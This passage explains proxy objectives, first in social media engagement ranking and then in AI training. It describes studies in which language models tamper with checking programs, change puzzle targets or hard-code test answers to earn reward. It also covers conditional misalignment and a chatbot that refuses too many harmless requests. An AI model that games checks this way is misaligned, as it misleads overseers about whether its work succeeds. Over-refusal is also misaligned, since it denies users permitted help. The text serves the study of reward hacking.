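Social media companies have removed proxies from recommenders that serve real users, using a simpler method than a path-specific objective. They change how much each kind of *engagement* counts toward a post's ranking. Engagement is anything a user does with a post, such as clicking, reacting, commenting or watching.

For each post it might show, the platform predicts how likely the user is to do each of these things. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with experts from seven large platforms and several universities. They report that the core of a ranker is typically a weighted sum of such predictions, for example

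score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + w₄ × expected viewing time.

Here P is a predicted probability, and the platform chooses the weights. Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top of the feed. Full rankers often have hundreds more terms.

Each prediction is a proxy for the post's value to the user. People click on what they expect to enjoy, but a misleading title can create that expectation. A reaction means that the post moved someone, though perhaps not in a way they welcomed. Comments take more effort, but not always much. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal Facebook documents, reports that Facebook once counted a comment containing only a full stop as much as 15 likes. Users can view posts for a long time because they are interested, but they can also stay up late doing so and regret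 it.

Engagement is also a proxy for the platform's own goal, which is usually *retention*, meaning that people keep choosing to come back. Removing a signal can therefore help users and hurt the platform, or the reverse.

### Two posts and one weight

Suppose a ranker compares two posts for the same user, with invented weights and predictions.

| | Weight | Friend's holiday photos | Accusation against a politician |
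|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chance of a like | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Chance of an angry reaction | 5 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Chance of a comment | 10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Expected minutes of viewing | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Score** | | **1.70** | **1.90** |
| **Score with no weight on anger** | | **1.70** | **1.40** |

The accusation ranks first until the platform sets the weight on angry reactions to zero. Whether this change helps the user depends on information that isn't in the table, such as whether the accusation is true.

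Removing the angry reaction might also leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose angry readers tend to comment, so the chance of a comment on the accusation is 8% instead of 4%. Its score without the angry reaction is then 1.80, and it still ranks first.

### Facebook's angry reaction

From 2017, Facebook's feed ranker counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. The company wanted people to post and talk more, and it took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression than a like would. But some people clicked "angry" because they disliked a post, and this led the ranker to show similar posts more often. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had encouraged this use in a public reply. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

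Facebook lowered the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in 2020, and to zero in September 2020. According to the documents that Merrill and Oremus describe, users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", and their activity did not change. Users probably benefited, but the article doesn't report how large the reductions were or how users rated the feed. Some users may have missed posts that angered them for good reason. One employee had pointed out that such posts might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

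The stable activity is less surprising given how rarely people used the angry reaction. A 2020 document lists 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At a weight of 1.5, angry reactions would have supplied about 0.8% of the points from these three signals. In the same adjustment, Facebook also raised the weights on "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction may not account for all the effects.

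Facebook also may not have discarded the information in angry reactions. In 2019 it had introduced a way to demote posts that received a disproportionate number of them. This resembles the lesson-plan case in which a measure correlates negatively with true value and should have a negative weight.

### YouTube's change from views to watch time

YouTube originally designed its search results and suggestions to increase views. On 15 March 2012, it made watch time the deciding factor instead. Views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), while the number of visitors held steady.

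Part of this drop may have been good for users. Someone looking for footage of a tennis match might click on three videos of people talking about the match before finding the footage. That produces four views, whereas a ranker that puts the footage first produces only one.

Sources disagree about the immediate effect on watch time. YouTube announced in 2012 that total watch time had risen immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported at about the same time that people were watching each video for longer but spending less time on the site overall. By 2015, watch time was growing by 50% a year, according to YouTube figures reported by Business Insider. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of that growth came from the change.

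YouTube replaced views with watch time, so its experience doesn't show what removing views alone would have done. A ranker with neither signal would have had to rely on weaker evidence, and might have served users worse than before. Watch time would also likely rise once it became the target. Cunningham and colleagues describe the new objective as a combination of clicks and watch time, so clicks still affected the ranking.

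More watch time benefits YouTube directly by letting it show more advertisements, but it benefits users only if they value what they watch. In 2019, Fortune reported that YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time". YouTube has since described surveys in which users rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five stars, and trains a model to predict the ratings of people who don't answer.

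### What platforms lose without engagement ranking

Platforms can go further and show posts mainly in chronological order, with little or no use of predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public results of such tests.

| Feed | Length of test | Change compared with the usual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, reported in 2018 | 10 days | Time spent down 3% and still falling |
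| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 20% |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 10% |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Several years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

Several platforms also told the workshop that retention fell substantially in their own long-running tests and stayed lower for months or years. These are losses for the platform, but a user who spends 20% less time on Facebook may have either lost something enjoyable or gained time for something better.

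Other measures suggest that users were worse off in some ways. In the 2020 tests, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, users without the usual ranking saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher. The usual rankings included signals of quality as well as engagement, and the switch to chronological order weakened or removed both. Some of the harm therefore resembles the loss of the revision alarm in the second small model, and these tests don't isolate the value of the engagement signals.

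### When quality signals offset the cost

A *quality signal* is a score for a post that does not depend on who sees it, such as an estimate of how toxic or informative the post is. Many workshop participants had found that such scores correlate negatively with predicted engagement. Giving them weight in the ranking should therefore reduce engagement, at least at first.

The loss can reverse with time. YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, and after three weeks watch time had fallen 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group that kept the old ranking. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing some quality signals for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

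Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch. In both cases, a test that short would probably have favoured the wrong decision for long-term retention.

The effect also depends on the kind of content. The largest effects in Facebook's test came from removing the signals for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. Users may click on these now but tire of the site later. Several participants reported that engagement and quality conflict most in posts about politics and health. In 2021, Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher when it expected people to comment on or share them, but kept doing so for other posts.

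Predicted answers to survey questions, such as whether a post was worth the user's time, can also compensate for removing engagement signals. Multiple platforms said at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of such a correlation. In a 15-day Facebook test, using the "worth your time" prediction to rank political content reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

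Higher retention doesn't necessarily mean that users are better off. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after a major change to the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so a real benefit would be hard to detect.

### Experiments with browser extensions

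Outside researchers can change a feed with a browser extension. This lets them measure users' ratings as well as time spent, but they can only rearrange, hide or add to what the platform sends. Their experiments therefore test adding another criterion to engagement ranking, not removing engagement signals.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024 preprint; study published in 2025) tested moving politically hostile posts down the feed on X. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán et al., 2025) tested hiding toxic posts and comments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) compared the usual feeds with five alternatives. Two reordered posts to favour constructive ones, two replaced political posts with others meant to bridge party lines,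 and one added news.

| | Participants | Length of change | Time spent | Users' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | 7 days | No significant change | While reading, anger down 5.1 points and sadness down 3.7, out of 100 |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 742 | 6 weeks | Facebook: down 1.3 minutes a day (9.2%) | Mixed, in a separate survey |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Index of experiences down 0.038 standard deviations |

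Piccardi and colleagues' result looks good for both users and platforms, but the experiment lasted only a week. The fall in anger and sadness did not show up in a survey afterwards. Users with less hostile feeds marked 4.15% of posts as favourites, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That difference was not statistically significant, but a larger study might find a real loss of engagement. In a parallel experiment with 529 other users, showing more hostile posts raised anger by about as much as showing fewer had lowered it.

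Hiding toxic posts clearly reduced engagement on Facebook, and users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites. To find out whether users were also worse off, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues surveyed 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which suggests that they disliked it. They did not want more money to read a post with swearing than a milder version, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. Removing both kinds of post would therefore lower engagement, but only removing the hateful ones seems likely to benefit readers.

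In Stray and colleagues' experiment, users spent more time on X, so its usual ranking had not maximised the time these users spent there. But they rated their experiences slightly worse overall. The decline in ratings came mainly from adding news (−0.068 standard deviations) and from replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes (−0.064). These two changes may have displaced posts that users valued. Favouring constructive posts while moving toxic ones down caused no significant decline.

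Stray and colleagues did reduce hostility between supporters of the two main American parties, by 0.027 standard deviations on average. That may be good for society even if users enjoy their feeds less. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, so they could not test how people would respond to the same changes on their phones.

Removing engagement ranking does not necessarily reverse the effects of introducing it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. According to Nature Asia's summary, the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political priorities more conservative. Switching it off had little effect on users' views or on whom they followed. Users who start following new accounts because of the algorithm may still see those accounts' posts in the chronological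 feed.

These experiments also leave creators' incentives almost unchanged, because a few thousand altered feeds hardly affect anyone's audience. When YouTube stopped ranking videos by views for all its users, people who made misleading videos lost income. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would also adapt if a platform favoured constructive posts for everyone, which could make the social benefits larger than in their experiment.

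## Reducing the reward for false passes in a programming task

Countdown-Code, released in March 2026, is a test environment for language models. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Researchers can directly measure whether the model solves the puzzle, whereas nobody can directly measure what a social media feed is worth to its users.

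The model receives two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains a program that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can pass the check without solving the puzzle. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A *true pass* earns both rewards, and a *false pass* earns only the proxy reward.

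In one puzzle, the numbers are 6, 10, 83 and 96, and the target is 57, which can be reached with 83 − 10 − 96/6. A model with seven billion parameters found no solution and rewrote the checking program to accept any answer. A smaller model changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

### A penalty of adjustable size

The researchers could not simply drop the check, since it provided the only reward. Instead they reduced the reward for false passes by a penalty p:

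- true pass: 1
- false pass: 1 − p
- failure: 0

The value of p determines how much the objective depends on the check alone. At p = 0, only passing the check counts. At p = 1, a false pass earns no more than a failure, and the training reward equals the true reward.

Suppose one policy gets 50% true passes and 30% false passes, and a more honest policy gets 60% true passes and no false passes. The first policy's expected reward is 0.5 + 0.3(1 − p).

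| Penalty p | 50% true passes, 30% false | 60% true passes, none false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The less honest policy solves half the puzzles whatever the penalty, so it does no worse on the true goal when its reward falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The objective ranks the more honest policy higher only when the penalty p is above 2/3, so a smaller penalty lowers the reward for cheating but not by enough.

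The penalty needed also depends on how good the model is at the puzzles. When the less honest policy doesn't tamper with the files, it succeeds in 50 of 70 attempts, or 71%. If tampering always works, its reward is 1 − p, which is higher than the average reward for an honest attempt until p exceeds 0.29. A model that solved only 20% of puzzles honestly would need a penalty above 0.8.

Even then, a model can try to solve the puzzle first and tamper only if it fails, which earns more than giving up for any p below 1. The designers would need a penalty above 1 to make tampering worse than failing.

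### Hacking rates and puzzles solved

The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters, first to imitate a stronger model's solutions that had passed the check, and then by reinforcement learning on the check. About 1.2% of the stronger model's passing solutions were false passes, which was enough to make some models hack heavily during reinforcement learning.

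They compared interventions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most susceptible to this effect. Two were prompt warnings not to tamper with the check, one stricter than the other. Three were penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The last two were removing the false passes from the examples before the imitation stage and *inoculation prompting*, described below.

| Intervention | Reward for a false pass | Hacking rate | True reward |
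|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Near 100% | Near 0 |
| Strict warning | 1 | Below 20% | Fell to 0 |
| Milder warning | 1 | Below 20% | Levelled off at about 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1 | Near 0 in normal use | Fell early, then recovered to about the level of the milder warning |
| Penalty | 1 − p | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Filtered examples | 1 | Near 0 | About 0.78 |

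All the interventions brought hacking below 20%, but only the penalties and the filtering preserved the model's ability to solve the puzzles. After training with the strict warning, the model solved none of them. Its low hacking rate alone would have made the training look successful, as it did for the agent with learned approval that seldom got even one box into the hole.

Larger penalties reduced hacking more than smaller ones, as the calculation above suggests. The results don't rule out that the model still tampered when it couldn't find an answer. Even with filtered examples, it failed to solve about 22% of the puzzles, so a model that cheated only on puzzles it couldn't solve could have a hacking rate close to 20%.

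Filtering gave the best result without changing the reward. A false pass would still have earned 1, but the model almost never tried one, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. The same mechanism stopped the tutor with sparse rewards from learning ten right choices in a row. Here it protects the true goal, but only while the model doesn't discover the hack by itself. Some models in the study, including the one that changed the target to 175, did discover a hack during reinforcement learning without having seen any examples.

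### Asking for the hack during training

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of the same name, in which developers keep the flawed training signal but tell the model in every training prompt to produce the unwanted behaviour. They remove this instruction when people use the model. The idea is that the model learns to cheat when told to, rather than in general.

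Wichers and colleagues tested this only in supervised training, where the model imitates fixed answers. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test by returning a stored value. They added an instruction to the training prompts, such as to write code that works only on the given test. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. They think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

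The method also reduced a model's reliance on a spurious feature. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings, and the others always had low ones. Wichers and colleagues told the model during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience. Once the instruction was removed, the model relied less on that feature, even though the feature had stayed in the data. On test data with the correlation reversed, training with the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation.

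They found no substantial loss of the desired skills in four such settings, but Countdown-Code showed a clear one. An important difference is that a model in reinforcement learning produces its own training examples. In Countdown-Code, the researchers told the model how to override the check, and it did so in nearly 100% of its training attempts. It got full reward while practising very little arithmetic, which probably explains why the true reward fell.

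Wichers and colleagues had suggested another way to use inoculation in reinforcement learning. The model would answer the ordinary prompt, and the developers would add the instruction only when they trained on those answers. The instruction would then not push the model to cheat while it generated them. The loss in Countdown-Code may therefore come from how the researchers applied inoculation, not from inoculation itself.

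Other results also suggest that inoculation is less reliable in reinforcement learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model exploited its grader in up to half of its answers, and inoculation reduced this only partially and inconsistently. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model suppressed the hacking, but it also blocked most of the useful learning, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

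The unwanted behaviour can also return in situations that resemble training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under an instruction to act as an evil assistant. They looked normal in standard tests but misbehaved under some other instructions, including harmless ones. Despite these limits, Anthropic has reported using the method to train its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026).

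### Cheating on other programming problems

A model might learn not to tamper with this check but still cheat elsewhere. Countdown-Code therefore tested its models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and on harder problems from the practice site LeetCode. The models could see some of the tests but not others.

Many models now cheated in a way they had not practised. One problem asks for the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. Both visible tests had the answer 1, and one model wrote a function that always returns 1. The researchers used an automatic monitor to separate such hacks from ordinary mistakes, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human raters' labels. They reported hacks as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

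| Hacks among passing HumanEval solutions, % | Before training | After training on Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 | 38 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, increasing the penalty lowered the rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems, so the benefit extended to a kind of cheating the penalty had never covered. These rates measure how the model passed the visible tests, not how many problems it solved, so we can't tell from them whether the penalty also improved its programming.

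### How much designers need to know about the true reward

To filter the examples, the designers need a reliable way to tell true passes from false ones, but they use it only once, on a fixed set of solutions. The penalty requires them to detect false passes throughout training. Detection is easy in Countdown-Code because every false pass involves a change to one of the files, and a program can compare each file with the original. Training directly on the true reward generally requires a correct judgement of every attempt, which may take far more resources. The researchers recommend filtering where designers have the resources to verify the examples, and a penalty otherwise.

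How much more work the true reward takes than a penalty depends on the detector, not on the size of p. If the detector catches every false pass, the designers can set p to 1 and get the true reward with no extra work. If it catches only 80% of them, a false pass still earns 0.2 on average at p = 1. A detector that wrongly flags true passes also reduces their reward, and a larger p reduces it further. Designers with an unreliable detector may therefore prefer a moderate penalty.

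The warnings, the penalty and this use of inoculation all require designers to know the loophole in advance, whereas MONA does not. Designers can realistically anticipate tampering with tests, which is a common hack. Loopholes in a chatbot's reward model are harder to anticipate, since the same sentence may be useful in one answer and padding in another.

### Estimating the exploitable part of a reward

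In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to estimate which part of such a reward a policy has exploited. They start with the finished policy and the model it was trained from, and don't need access to the original reward model.

The first step is to train a new network to reconstruct the reward. For each prompt, the network receives one answer from the finished policy and four from the starting model, and is trained to score the finished policy's answer highest. Its scores therefore reflect what training made the policy do more often. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and original scores was between 0.81 and 0.89.

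Next, the researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. The score is the sum of these features' contributions, which can be positive or negative. The researchers collect 100 to 500 answers known to be hacks. They flag a feature if it raises the score of these answers and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. In a test of length bias, they flagged 22 features, which represented wordiness, repetition, needless caveats and padding with lists.

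The score is now the sum of a clean part and an exploitable part. Beigi and colleagues continue training the policy on the clean part alone, or on the clean part minus a multiple of the exploitable part. For example, if a padded answer has a clean score of 2.0 and an exploitable score of 1.5, and a concise answer has 2.2 and 0.1, the padded answer has the higher sum but the concise answer has the higher clean score.

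| Reward | Padded answer | Concise answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts added | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Clean part only | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Clean part minus exploitable part | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Using only the clean part of the reward corresponds to setting the penalty p to 1 in Countdown-Code, since the exploit then earns no reward. Subtracting the exploitable part corresponds to setting p above 1.

Beigi and colleagues tested both versions on a constructed case with a known true reward, on length bias, and on a chatbot that refused too many harmless requests. The first two rows below come from the constructed case.

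| | Original training | Length penalty | Clean part only | Exploitable part subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.52 | 3.85 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| Training reward minus true reward | 1.86 | 1.32 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Win rate at equal length, % | 50.0 | 56.2 | 63.5 | 67.2 |
| Harmless requests refused, % | 23.4 | 16.8 | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| Harmful requests refused, % | 89.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 91.2 |

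The original training reward, which is the sum of the first two rows, fell from 5.38 to 4.83 when the policy trained on only the clean part, while the true reward rose by 0.69. A designer who looked only at the original reward would have thought the policy had got worse. The chatbot also refused fewer harmless requests and was no less likely to refuse harmful ones, so the flagged features apparently carried little of the information it needed to recognise harm.

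Subtracting the exploitable part did better than ignoring it on all five measures. One likely reason is that training starts from a policy that already hacks and penalizes moving away from that policy. If padding stops earning reward, training does little to reduce it unless padding also lowers the clean score. A negative reward discourages padding directly.

The method depends on examples of known hacks, so it may miss a hack nobody has anticipated. It also repairs a policy only after developers have trained it. Beigi and colleagues report that general capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's, but their comparison of these repair methods doesn't include tests of general knowledge or mathematics. Countdown-Code provides firmer evidence on task performance, because checking the arithmetic shows conclusively whether the model solved the puzzle.
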